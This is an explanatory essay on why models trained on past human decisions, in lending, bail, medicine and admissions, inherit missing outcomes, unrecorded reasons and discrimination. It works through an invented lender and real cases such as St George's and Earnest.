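A more careful lender would match each refused applicant with approved ones whose files look the same, and give those borrowers more weight. This works if approved and refused applicants with the same file are equally likely to repay. It fails if the officer refused someone for a good reason that isn't in the file. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac that made a similar assumption about sentencing in Virginia. To estimate what would happen if judges followed a risk score, Stevenson and Doleac assumed that jailed people would reoffend at the same rate as released people with the same score, which they acknowledged as a limitation.

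In their paper on long-term fairness, Valdrighi and colleagues show how much poor predictions about refused applicants can distort a group's estimated repayment rate. The error in the estimate is r × ε, where r is the share of the group that the lender refused and ε is the average error in its predictions for those people. Suppose a lender refuses 60% of thin-file applicants and predicts that 82.5% of those refused would have repaid, when the true figure is 62%. Then ε is about 21 percentage points, and the estimate for all thin-file applicants is about 12.5 points too high. If the lender refuses one group more often than another, its estimate for that group will be further off even when its predictions about refused applicants are equally poor for both.

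Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and rather than guess whether they repaid, a lender can often find out from a credit bureau. But another lender approved these applicants, perhaps for a smaller loan or at a higher interest rate, and the data still leave out applicants whom every lender refused.

### What can be tested without the missing outcomes

Tests that use only approved applicants can be worthless. One common measure of fairness compares the share of creditworthy people in each group whom the lender approves. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that among approved applicants this share is 100% in every group, so the measure would show no unfairness however badly the lender treated everyone else.

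When a lender uses its model at a new branch, the applicants there may differ from those in its record. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both this difference and the missing outcomes by giving each known outcome two weights. Officers A and B approved 40% of thin files overall, so the first weight counts each thin-file borrower as 1/0.4, or 2.5, applicants. If thin files make up half of the applications in the record but three-quarters at the new branch, the second weight is 0.75/0.5, or 1.5. Multiplied together, the weights make each thin-file borrower count 3.75 times and each long-file borrower 0.625 times.

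Suppose the model is wrong about 10% of the long-file borrowers and 20% of the thin-file ones. Its error rate on the 600 loans in the record is 13.3%, but the weighted estimate for the new branch is 17.5%. Ulichney and Coston's full method also predicts the model's errors directly from the applicants' features, which makes the estimate more reliable. In experiments on intensive-care records, its estimates were closer to the model's true error than those from methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

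The calculation requires that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval and that the new branch has no kinds of applicant missing from the record. It also assumes that officers chose at random among people with the same file, and that people with the same file behave alike in both places. Ulichney and Coston note that the available data can't directly test the last two assumptions. If A and B spotted the better thin-file applicants by what those applicants said in interviews, the model's error rate among the refused ones could be well above 20%.

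Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask what someone can establish without assuming anything about how officers chose. The question matters in United States law, where an employer may have to abandon a selection method that disadvantages some group if a less discriminatory one would serve its legitimate interests equally well. Proving that such a method exists seems to require knowing how rejected applicants would have performed.

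Missing outcomes don't always prevent us from judging a decision rule. The loan officers approved 98% of applicants with long files and steady incomes. If 97% of those borrowers repaid, about 95% of the whole group would repay even if everyone the officers refused would have defaulted. A rule that refuses many of these people therefore makes avoidable mistakes, whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole decision rules. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in approval rates between two groups, then check whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make the current rule one of the best available. If none would, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Their draft dates from October 2026, and they are still preparing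 software and applications to real data. It is not yet known how often real records will be complete enough to give a clear answer.

### How refusals remove the evidence

The missing results discussed so far come from people's past decisions. Once a model makes the decisions, it also determines what the next record contains. If the lender adopts the pooled model, which refuses every thin file, next year's record will show 500 refusals for 500 thin files. The model matched only 70% of the officers' decisions, but it will match this record perfectly. The new applicants' files will be consistent with any repayment rate from 0% to 100%. The older loans will still provide some evidence, unless the lender deletes their records.

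Training on outcomes doesn't prevent this. Suppose a lender makes ten loans to a new kind of applicant, 85% of whom would repay. There is an 18% chance that seven or fewer will repay. If the lender then concludes that such applicants are too risky and stops lending to them, it will never see the results that would change its mind. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because a lender that is too generous will soon see the defaults.

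*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can lead a model as far from the right answer as its design allows, even when the applicants never change. In the paper's example, 90% of applicants are of one kind, 10% are of another, and everyone would repay. The model has a single weight, which can be zero or can favour the smaller group. If the weight starts even slightly above zero, the lender refuses the whole larger group. It then has results only from the smaller group, all of them good, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. Every loan is repaid, but the lender refuses 90% of applicants, all of whom would also have repaid. The example is deliberately extreme, and a more flexible model might do better, but it shows that more rounds of retraining won't necessarily help.

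Their remedy is to keep the refused applicants in the training data. For each one, the lender supplies a range for the chance of repayment, and the training penalises the model according to the least favourable value in that range. The resulting model stays within a bounded distance of the one that complete data would give, and the bound shrinks as the ranges get narrower or the lender refuses fewer people. In lending simulations, this approach did nearly as well as training with every outcome known. But it relies on the ranges containing the true chance of repayment, and a lender that knows nothing about a group can only give a range of 0% to 100%.

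Hospitals face a particularly serious version of the same loop. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have recovered, because doctors limited or withdrew life support or something else, such as organ failure, intervened. Researchers have often counted such patients as failures to recover. A model trained that way largely learns when doctors stopped treatment. If doctors rely on the model, they may stop treating similar patients, whose deaths will then seem to confirm its predictions.

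Shen and colleagues also used estimates from three to five experts who had reviewed each uncertain case and judged the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. Models that were about equally good at ranking patients with known outcomes could give very different forecasts for the uncertain ones, so the usual tests would have missed the difference. Training the new model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes. The experts can also be wrong, and they may share the pessimism that led doctors to stop treatment.

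Critics saw a similar loop in a tool that the UK Home Office used to sort visa applications. The tool rated applicants red, amber or green, partly by nationality, and officials examined red cases more closely. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged it in court, arguing that closer examination led to more refusals for some nationalities, which then helped justify rating those nationalities as risky. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before the court had ruled on their argument. Officials still made the final decisions, which suggests that a loop of this kind doesn't require full automation.

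### Approving some applicants at random

The most direct way to break the loop is to approve some of the people the model would refuse, and to choose them by lot. Computer scientists call this exploration. Valdrighi and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues that a system learning from selective labels has to make some of its decisions at random if it is to avoid making its bias worse. (Some hiring tools now explore in this way.)

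Suppose the lender's model rejects all 500 thin files a year, and the lender approves one in ten of them at random. If the true repayment rate is 70%, about 35 of the 50 borrowers will repay, and the lender will lose about $2,500. It will learn the rate to within about 13 percentage points, when it would otherwise have no new evidence. To learn it to within five points, it would need about 320 loans, at a total cost of about $16,000. If the true rate is 90%, the first 50 loans will make about $2,500, and the lender will discover a group of customers it had been turning away. It can't know the rate in advance, so it should set a limit on how much it is prepared to lose.

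A lottery has an advantage over reject inference because a random draw can't depend on anything missing from the file. The lender also knows each person's chance of approval because it set that chance. If a borrower had a one-in-ten chance, the lender can count that person's result ten times to represent the others who might have been drawn.

To save money, the lender could give applicants just below its cut-off a higher chance of approval and those far below a very small one. It would make fewer bad loans, but its estimates for the riskiest applicants would become unstable. One borrower approved with a 1% chance would count as 100 people, so a single default could change those estimates substantially.

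A default can also hurt borrowers by damaging their credit for years. In other settings, random choices may be unacceptable. Few courts would release dangerous defendants at random to find out what they do, and a hospital could hardly choose at random whose life support to continue.

If a lottery isn't possible, differences between deciders may be the best substitute. The difference between officers A and B is unfair to applicants, but combined with random assignment, it gives the lender its only evidence about the people B refused. Replacing both officers with one consistent model would remove the unfairness, but the lender would lose that evidence unless it kept sending some thin files to A.

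## Reasons the record leaves out

Officer A lent to 150 of the 250 people with thin files, and the record doesn't show how A chose them. A may have learned something in interviews that A didn't record. Even when a file includes a reason, the officer may have written down an acceptable reason instead of the real one. Both problems affect what a model learns, and neither is obvious to someone who has only the files.

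### What a model learns in place of a missing fact

Suppose A asked everyone with a thin file for proof of two years' rent paid on time, and approved exactly those who had it. The lender's form has no box for rent, but it has one for how long applicants have lived at their current address. Those who have lived there longer are more likely to have the proof.

| Time at address | Had proof of rent (approved) | No proof (refused) | Approval rate |
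|---|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | 120 | 30 | 80% |
| Less than three years | 30 | 70 | 30% |

A model trained on these decisions would approve the first group and refuse the second. It would agree with A on 190 of the 250 files, or 76%, compared with 60% for a model that ignored addresses. The address therefore looks like part of A's standard, although A never considered it. In the 60 files where the model disagrees with A, it would approve 30 people who had no proof of rent and refuse 30 who had it.

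Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If the model adds up weighted features, the weight it gives to the address when rent is missing is

β₁ + β₂ × Cov(address, rent) / Var(address)

where β₁ and β₂ are the weights that address and rent would get if the file contained both. Here β₁ is 0, because A ignored addresses, and β₂ is 1. The fraction is the difference between the two groups' chances of having proof, 0.8 − 0.3, so the address gets a weight of 0.5. More files from the same office would give the same answer with greater confidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes the same effect at a university that predicts students' performance from test scores. If the data leave out educational opportunity, which tends to raise both scores and performance, the test gets credit for some of its effect.

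The substitution does the most damage when the model is used somewhere new. In a town where people move often, perhaps only 50 of 250 applicants have lived in one place for three years, though 150 can prove they paid their rent. A would approve 150 applicants, and the model would approve 50.

Sometimes no recorded feature correlates with the missing one. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a program that learns to drive from drone footage. The drone records where the cars are, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver can see. In the paper's simplified version, the right action depends on both the positions and the light, and the driver always chooses it. The light is on half the time regardless of the positions, so the footage shows the driver accelerating half the time for every arrangement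 of cars. A program that copies these frequencies perfectly accelerates at random and scores 0.5, while the driver scores 1.

A missing fact doesn't always matter this much. Zhang and colleagues study the case where we know only which factors affect which. They prove that a copy is then sure to do as well as the expert only if the recorded facts account for every link between the decision and the result, apart from the decision's own effect. If A had favoured supporters of a certain football team, and they repaid no better or worse than anyone else, the lender could leave football out of its model without harming repayment, but would still be mistaken about what A was doing.

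*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates facts that the expert saw from facts that nobody saw, and uses earlier events to infer some of what the expert knew. This may help with driving, where earlier events affect later ones, but a loan file usually has only one decision and little history.

### Testing whether deciders knew more than the file

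The researchers who read 100 puzzling bail rulings from Harris County attributed all of them to errors or gaps in the data. But reading files one by one is slow and depends on the reader's judgment. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a statistical test and tried it on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Hospitals assess such patients with a score based on nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and blood tests. The score leaves out blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse. A hospital may have no record that a patient takes them, but a doctor can ask the patient.

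The researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine facts. A pair is informative when doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need hospital care. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine facts, they would have admitted the wrong patient about as often as the right one. Among 1,000 pairs, 44 were of this kind, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them, a split that chance alone would almost never produce.

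Yet just 55% of the doctors' decisions were right. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% needed it. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and included 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with the doctors' 99%. A hospital that compared only these figures might replace the doctors with the score and lose information that the score can't supply.

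The test doesn't show what the doctors knew, or whether that information was elsewhere in the patient's medical record. It also assumes that the decision doesn't change the outcome, which is doubtful when the decision is whether to treat someone in hospital. A lender would also struggle to use the test, because it needs outcomes for refused applicants too.

Extra knowledge is useful to an institution only when it would change a decision. The invented lender breaks even when an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying. If an interview raises an officer's estimate from 85% to 95%, the lender approves the loan either way. If it raises the estimate from 75% to 85%, a refusal becomes an approval with an expected profit of $25. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that the value of consulting a person equals the average gain from the decisions that the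 person's information would change.

They illustrate this with five radiologists, each of whom looked for five conditions in 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists' readings improved a model's predictions. When false alarms and missed conditions were treated as equally bad, all 25 combinations of radiologist and condition included cases where the reading changed the best decision. When a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a missed condition, only seven combinations did, even though the radiologists knew just as much. An institution deciding which missing facts to start recording should therefore begin with those that settle doubtful cases.

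### The Earnest settlement

A dispute over student loans shows how one lender's files can have several gaps. In July 2025, Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle an investigation by the state's attorney general. The settlement took the place of a court case, and Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking any law. The allegations appear in the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that the attorney general's office prepared for filing in court.

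Earnest's software scored applicants and recommended whether to lend to them and at what interest rate. Under the company's written policy, only a senior credit officer or a credit committee could approve exceptions. But according to the filing, underwriters, the employees who assess applications, could in practice override both recommendations until 2018. Earnest had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice for recording them. It gave underwriters a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on how to weigh them. For example, an underwriter could offer someone with a job at a top law firm a lower rate than their score indicated. The filing alleges that applicants in similar financial circumstances sometimes got different results.

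The scores in such files would not match the decisions, and nothing in the files would explain the difference. If the data also left out the applicant's employer, a model trained on it might link the law-firm discount to the applicant's university, just as the model of officer A linked rent to addresses.

The filing also describes recorded reasons that were wrong. United States law requires a lender that refuses a loan to give specific reasons. Earnest's employees chose up to three from a drop-down menu. The company's models used the applicant's type of degree, the rank of the school and the default rate among its former students, but at various times the menu lacked reasons based on education. When the real reason was missing, the employee picked another. Earnest later had a model generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why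 the software had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached that result.

Suppose officer B at the invented lender refused 120 thin-file applicants because of their short credit history and 80 because their jobs sounded insecure in the interview. The menu has no entry for insecure jobs, so B selected "insufficient credit history" for all 200. The lender then decides to accept rent payments as credit history, expecting this to solve the problem for all 200. But B would still refuse the 80 whose jobs sounded insecure. A model trained to predict the recorded reasons could match all 200, and a lender relying on it would have the same false expectation.

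The office's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), says that Earnest trained its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". The filing is more specific about those decisions. Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, and the complaint about it concerns people's choice of the variables and weights they thought would predict default. The complaint about the model for new student loans, a product launched in 2019, is that Earnest designed it "in part or in whole" to replicate its decisions on refinancing applicants. The press release alone could suggest that every model learned from underwriters' decisions on individual applicants.

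Only the second allegation describes learning from a decision record. Even then, the older decisions were partly the scorecard's recommendations and partly the underwriters' overrides, and the filing doesn't give the proportions. The new model may have learned mainly from the old one. If so, its agreement with past decisions would partly reflect the guesses of the people who chose the original weights, and would be no evidence that those guesses were right. (The filing also makes allegations under disparate impact law, which concerns practices that disadvantage a protected group.)

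### Why asking the deciders isn't enough

Asking people how they decide may not fill every gap in the record, because some of what they know may be tacit, as the builders of expert systems discovered. An experienced officer may find an applicant's story unconvincing but be unable to say which detail caused the doubt. People can also be confident but wrong when they describe their own rules.

In 1993 researchers tested this with 35 family doctors around Plymouth, England. Each doctor read descriptions of 130 imaginary patients and rated how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The descriptions covered 13 facts, which the researchers varied almost independently to estimate how much each one affected a doctor's ratings. Afterwards they asked the doctors how much each fact had mattered. *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues,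 1995) reports usable ratings from 33 doctors and interviews with 34.

| Fact about the patient | Doctors who said it affected them (of 34) | Doctors whose ratings showed an effect (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 31 | 22 |
| Smoking | 30 | 14 |
| High blood pressure | 32 | 8 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

The average doctor claimed to have used about ten of the 13 facts, but only about four had a detectable effect on the doctor's ratings. Doctors were usually right when they said they had ignored a fact, but less reliable when they said they had used one. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because 130 ratings are too few to detect a weak influence reliably.

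The researchers suggest that the doctors knew which facts were medically relevant but couldn't weigh so many at once. In that case, the doctors' stated policies may be closer to what they would endorse on reflection than their ratings are. A model trained on the ratings would give little weight to family history, which 31 of the 34 doctors said they took into account.

In interviews, doctors also gave reasons that the ratings could not show. Eleven doctors were measurably less likely to prescribe for smokers, although smoking raises the risk of heart disease. Some who took this view thought the drug would be wasted on smokers, others wanted to withhold it until the patient changed their behaviour, and some asked why they should help people who would not help themselves. These values are very different, but each would lower the weight on smoking.

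Other studies have found better self-knowledge. *Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients* also studied family doctors prescribing for high cholesterol and rated their insight into their own strategies as good. Most of those doctors used only two or three of the eight facts they were given. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked members of the public to make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine ways, then report how much each feature had mattered. The average correlation between the weights people reported and those implied by their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Some people had relied on a single feature, which made their weights easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly.

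Morris and colleagues criticise early studies for assuming that everyone adds up all the features, when many people take shortcuts. The Plymouth researchers made the same assumption, so they may have misjudged some doctors. But the people choosing homes and films were satisfying their own tastes and reported on their choices right afterwards. A loan officer describing years of work has a harder task, and may want to sound as if they follow the manual. Participants in all of these studies also received a list of the relevant facts. An interviewer who doesn't know that officers react to an applicant's tone of voice may never ask about it.

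### Recording reasons when the decision is made

An institution can have its decision-makers write down their reasons while they still remember the case. This can capture facts that no standard form would include. At Georgia State University, five advisers supported 520 students in a trial of an advising programme that used software to flag students at risk. For each of the 5,269 meetings they logged, the advisers chose the advice they had given from a list of 20 kinds and could add a comment. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 1,888 comments and found references to family circumstances, money trouble and career plans that were missing from the software's data.

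Some kinds of advice in the logs were related to students' later results in ways that the recorded data did not explain. The researchers estimate that about two in three interventions may have drawn on knowledge outside the record. They also prove that the logs alone can't establish that advisers used such knowledge, partly because good advice can itself improve a student's results. The advisers' comments support the estimate by showing what they knew. But comments were optional, and advisers left them for at most 36% of meetings, so the cases they explained may not be typical.

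Writing reasons can also improve the decision. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, gave Chinese judges information meant to make them dislike a defendant. This information had significantly less influence on judges who had to write their reasons before deciding. Making judges pause to think had a similar effect, so the benefit may come from slowing down rather than from writing. When judges left the writing to someone else, as many do with law clerks, their bias grew stronger. The same could happen at an institution where software drafts the reasons after an officer has decided.

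Even a reason written promptly and carefully may be a justification rather than the actual cause of a decision. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a real international case. They varied the defendant's legally irrelevant personal characteristics and whether a weak precedent supported one side. The rates at which judges upheld the original ruling for the two defendants differed by 45 percent, while the precedent had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. The influence of sympathy may not be general, since Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, found no sign of it when 61 federal judges decided a car accident case.

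Written reasons can also leave out an influence that most people would consider respectable. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a ruling. In an experiment by Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021), they usually read precedents before statutes, and the precedents seemed to affect their decisions significantly, but the judges rarely mentioned them. In both countries, the judges wrote what the law allowed. A model that learned from their opinions would give precedent too much weight in the American experiment and too little in the Chinese one.

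Loan officers writing for an auditor have the same incentive to give only permitted reasons. More detailed explanations won't necessarily reveal the real ones. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) found that judges can use a range of legal arguments to justify decisions influenced by improper factors. Commercial stores of "decision traces", which keep such explanations for AI systems to read, can preserve plausible excuses as easily as real reasons.

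A lender can learn more from its officers by asking for facts before asking for a justification. A colleague can check "showed 24 months of rent receipts" but not "seemed reliable". The officer should enter the fact before deciding, and the form should have space for anything its designers left out. The settlement requires Earnest to keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used it, the decision and any loan's payment history. Earnest must also document decisions in which underwriters used their judgment and have a way to check the reason given in every refusal notice. These records would show that an override happened, but they might not show why.

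The lender also needs to record reasons for approvals. If officers explain only their refusals, as the law on credit notices encourages, the record will never show that A relied on rent receipts, because A used them to approve applicants. Comparing approvals with refusals can also show that a stated reason is incomplete. B refused 200 people with thin files, citing "insufficient credit history", but approved 50 others whose files were just as thin. Something else must have separated the two groups, possibly just B's mood, and the lender can ask B about specific cases.

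## Discrimination carried over from past decisions

An officer who refuses people because of their ethnic origin is unlikely to write that in the file. A model trained on the officer's decisions can still learn to refuse the same people if the refusals follow a pattern and the files contain information that distinguishes the groups. The best-known case began in the 1970s at a London medical school.

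### St George's Hospital Medical School

Geoffrey Franglen was vice-dean of St George's and one of the assessors who read its applications. The assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone, and about 70% of the rest received an offer, so the first reading mattered a great deal. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* describes how Franglen studied the way assessors made these first decisions and wrote a program to mimic them. He wanted to save work and remove inconsistencies between assessors.

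By 1979, after some adjustment, the program's decisions matched the selection panel's 90–95% of the time. The school's administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the panel, and by 1982 it did all the initial screening.

The application form didn't ask about race, so the program classified applicants by surname and place of birth. Lower scores were better. A non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score, and being a woman added three on average. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the program in use in November 1986 and asked the operator to enter the same applicant twice, once as a white man and once as a non-white woman. The man scored 19 and the woman 37, a difference equal to the sum of the two penalties. Collier recalls that the man would have got an interview and the woman a rejection.

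Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that could investigate breaches of Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that each year as many as 60 applicants out of 2,000 may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. That is about one in 25 of the applicants the school refused at this stage, too few to notice by reading a handful of rejections.

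Lowry and Macpherson stress that the bias came from the school's own selectors and that the program added none. The program's high agreement with the panel had persuaded the school to adopt it, but also showed how faithfully it copied the panel's prejudice. People at the school had several chances to notice the bias. An internal review found the weights on name and birthplace, but Franglen assured the committee that they came from past admissions data and would make little difference. According to Collier, a junior administrator raised the problem in 1984, and a manager told him to keep it confidential.

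St George's had a higher proportion of students with non-European names than many of its peers, about 12% compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. These students sat their finals between 1982 and 1984, so people, rather than the program, had probably selected most of them. The comparison is also weak evidence of fairness unless we know how many people with such names applied to each school. The commission therefore recommended that the national application form include a question about racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minority applicants should require identifying them, but without that information nobody could check whether schools were discriminating.

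It was easy to have the program score the same applicant twice, once as a white man and once as a non-white woman, whereas a human assessor would probably have noticed the repetition. The program's written weights also gave the commission firm evidence. Other schools may have been just as prejudiced without leaving such clear proof. In *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990. After allowing for qualifications and some other differences, they found that applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted. The disadvantage was statistically significant at 12 of the 28 schools.

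In the same study, a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to names. An engineer who trained a model on those decisions, leaving out ethnic origin but keeping surnames, would have removed very little of the discrimination.

### Labels, measurements and proxies

The prejudice at St George's entered the program through the labels, because the program had to match the panel's gradings as the correct answers. Similarly, if a lender's officers refused creditworthy immigrants, a model trained on those decisions learns to refuse them too. More detailed files won't help, because the labels would still be wrong.

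Even with accurate labels, a recorded fact can measure one group less accurately than another. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, mention arrest records, which police collect disproportionately in heavily patrolled areas. Suppose people in two districts break the law equally often, but police catch one offence in five in the first district and one in ten in the second. A court that counts past arrests would conclude that people from the first district offend twice as often. Credit history has a similar weakness, because a lender usually sees only what domestic credit bureaus have recorded. An immigrant who repaid loans for 20 years in another country can have an empty file.

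Proxies such as surnames let a model treat groups differently even when the data don't record group membership. If the labels are fair and the other measurements are equally good for everyone, a surname does little harm, because it doesn't improve the predictions and training gives it little weight. If the labels are biased, the surname helps the model predict them, so training gives it more weight. Deleting surnames may only shift that weight to birthplace or the languages an applicant speaks.

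*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes this difficulty in an experimental hiring tool, based on interviews with five people familiar with it. From 2014 a team built 500 models that recognised some 50,000 terms from ten years of past applicants' résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon neutralised these terms, but with 50,000 terms nobody could be sure of having found every proxy for gender. The tool also favoured verbs that male engineers use more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

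Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results, though accounts of the case often mention only the bias. Dastin doesn't say whether Amazon trained the models to predict hiring decisions or something else, so the case is better evidence about proxies than about biased labels. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

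### What the pooled model does to immigrants

Suppose 300 of the invented lender's 1,000 applicants are recent immigrants. Most of them have thin files because they have had little time to build a credit history in their new country. The officers approved 80% of applicants with long files and 40% of those with thin ones, whether or not they were immigrants.

| | Long files | Thin files | Approved by the officers | Approved by the pooled model |
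|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent immigrants (300) | 60 | 240 | 144 (48%) | 60 (20%) |
| Other applicants (700) | 440 | 260 | 456 (65%) | 440 (63%) |

The pooled model approves only long files. It isn't given anyone's immigration status, yet it widens the gap in approval rates between immigrants and other applicants from 17 percentage points to 43. Other applicants' total approvals barely change, since they lose 104 on thin files and gain 88 on long ones, but immigrants lose 96 and gain 12. This can happen even if neither officer was prejudiced, because the model turned a preference for long files into a fixed rule and few immigrants have long files.

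File length is a partial proxy for immigration, since 48% of people with thin files are immigrants, compared with 12% of those with long files. But unlike a surname, file length may also help the lender predict default, so the lender can't delete it and expect to make the same profit.

Whether the model's rule is justified depends on who would repay. Some applicants have thin files because they immigrated recently, while others have lived in the country for years without building up a record. Suppose 85% of the immigrants with thin files would repay, but only 60% of the other applicants with thin files would. The average for all 500 is then 72%, below the 80% at which the lender breaks even, so a model that uses only file length refuses them all. The lender could have expected to earn $25 on each loan to the 240 immigrants, or $6,000 in total.

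A foreign credit report or proof of rent would help the lender distinguish between these applicants one by one. If the immigrants with thin files would also repay only 60% of the time, the same gap in approvals would reflect a real difference in risk. The approval rates are the same in both cases, so the lender can't use them to tell which case it faces.

### Why a biased model can pass a fairness test

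Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness. The simplest, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates across groups, and the pooled model fails it. Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates only among people who deserve approval, such as borrowers who would repay. Equalised odds also requires equal approval rates among those who don't, such as borrowers who would default. Calibration requires predicted probabilities to match outcomes in each group, so that 80% of the people given an 80% chance of repaying do repay. If the groups' true repayment rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't satisfy both calibration and equalised odds, so an institution may have to choose between them.

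All of these measures except demographic parity require the tester to know the right answer for each applicant. If the tester uses past decisions as the right answers, a model can pass the test because it discriminates in the same way the deciders did.

A different lender might have 100 immigrant applicants and 100 others, with 80 people in each group who would repay. Its officers approve all 80 non-immigrants who would repay but only 40 of the 80 immigrants who would, and they refuse everyone else. One model copies these decisions perfectly, while another approves exactly the people who would repay.

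| | Model that copies the officers | Model that approves everyone who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of people the officers approved | 100% in both groups | 100% in both groups |
| Approval of people the officers refused | 0% in both groups | 67% of immigrants, 0% of others |
| Approval of people who would repay | 50% of immigrants, 100% of others | 100% in both groups |
| Approval of people who would default | 0% in both groups | 0% in both groups |

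Judged against the officers' decisions, the copy is perfectly accurate and satisfies equalised odds. The better model appears to make 40 mistakes, all in favour of immigrants. An auditor who used this test would therefore recommend the discriminatory model.

A test against past decisions can still detect unfairness that a model adds to them. At the lender with officers A and B, the pooled model approves 48 of the 144 immigrants whom the officers approved, or 33%, compared with 77% of the other applicants they approved. That gap would alert the lender to the effect of the rule on thin files, but it wouldn't show whether A and B had been fair.

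Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects more broadly to such measures. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people", and that we need to look at the organisation using it. For example, a lender could equalise its approval rates while its branch staff discouraged immigrants from applying. This is a good reason to look beyond the statistics, though without them the pooled model's effect would have been easy to miss.

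### Unfairness that remains after a correction

A lender that knows its old decisions were biased could test its model against repayment instead. But it has repayment records only for the people it approved, and Kallus and Zhou show that the old bias can survive an attempt to remove it. They study a common correction, which sets a separate cut-off for each group so that the model approves the same share of good borrowers in each.

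Suppose 100 immigrants and 100 non-immigrants would repay a loan, and in each group their credit scores are spread evenly from 1 to 100. The loan officers approved non-immigrants who scored above 20, but approved immigrants only if they scored above 60. The lender now wants its model to approve 75% of those who would repay in each group.

| | Good borrowers in the record | Corrected cut-off | Approved, of those in the record | Approved, of all 100 who would repay |
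|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 40 | Above 70 | 30 (75%) | 30% |
| Others | 80 | Above 40 | 60 (75%) | 60% |

The model looks fair in the record, but among everyone who would repay, it approves twice as many non-immigrants as immigrants. A single cut-off of 40 would have approved 60% of each group. But in the record, that cut-off would approve all 40 immigrants and only 75% of non-immigrants, so the lender would have wrongly concluded that the cut-off favoured immigrants and adjusted it.

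Kallus and Zhou express the remaining gap in terms of how far the record misleads the lender about each group. For any group, let

Δ = (share of good borrowers in the record below the cut-off) − (share of all creditworthy applicants below it)

In the example, Δ is 25% − 40% = −15 points for the others and 25% − 70% = −45 points for immigrants. The gap after the correction is the difference between them, −15 − (−45) = 30 points.

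The officers gave immigrants less benefit of the doubt, so only immigrants with excellent scores entered the record. Creditworthy immigrants therefore appear to have higher scores than they do, and the correction sets the standard for new immigrant applicants by those inflated scores. Kallus and Zhou prove that whenever Δ is higher for one group than for the other throughout the relevant range of cut-offs, the corrected model disadvantages the group with the lower Δ. The result doesn't apply to every biased record. In this example, no gap would have remained if the officers had used the same cut-off for both groups.

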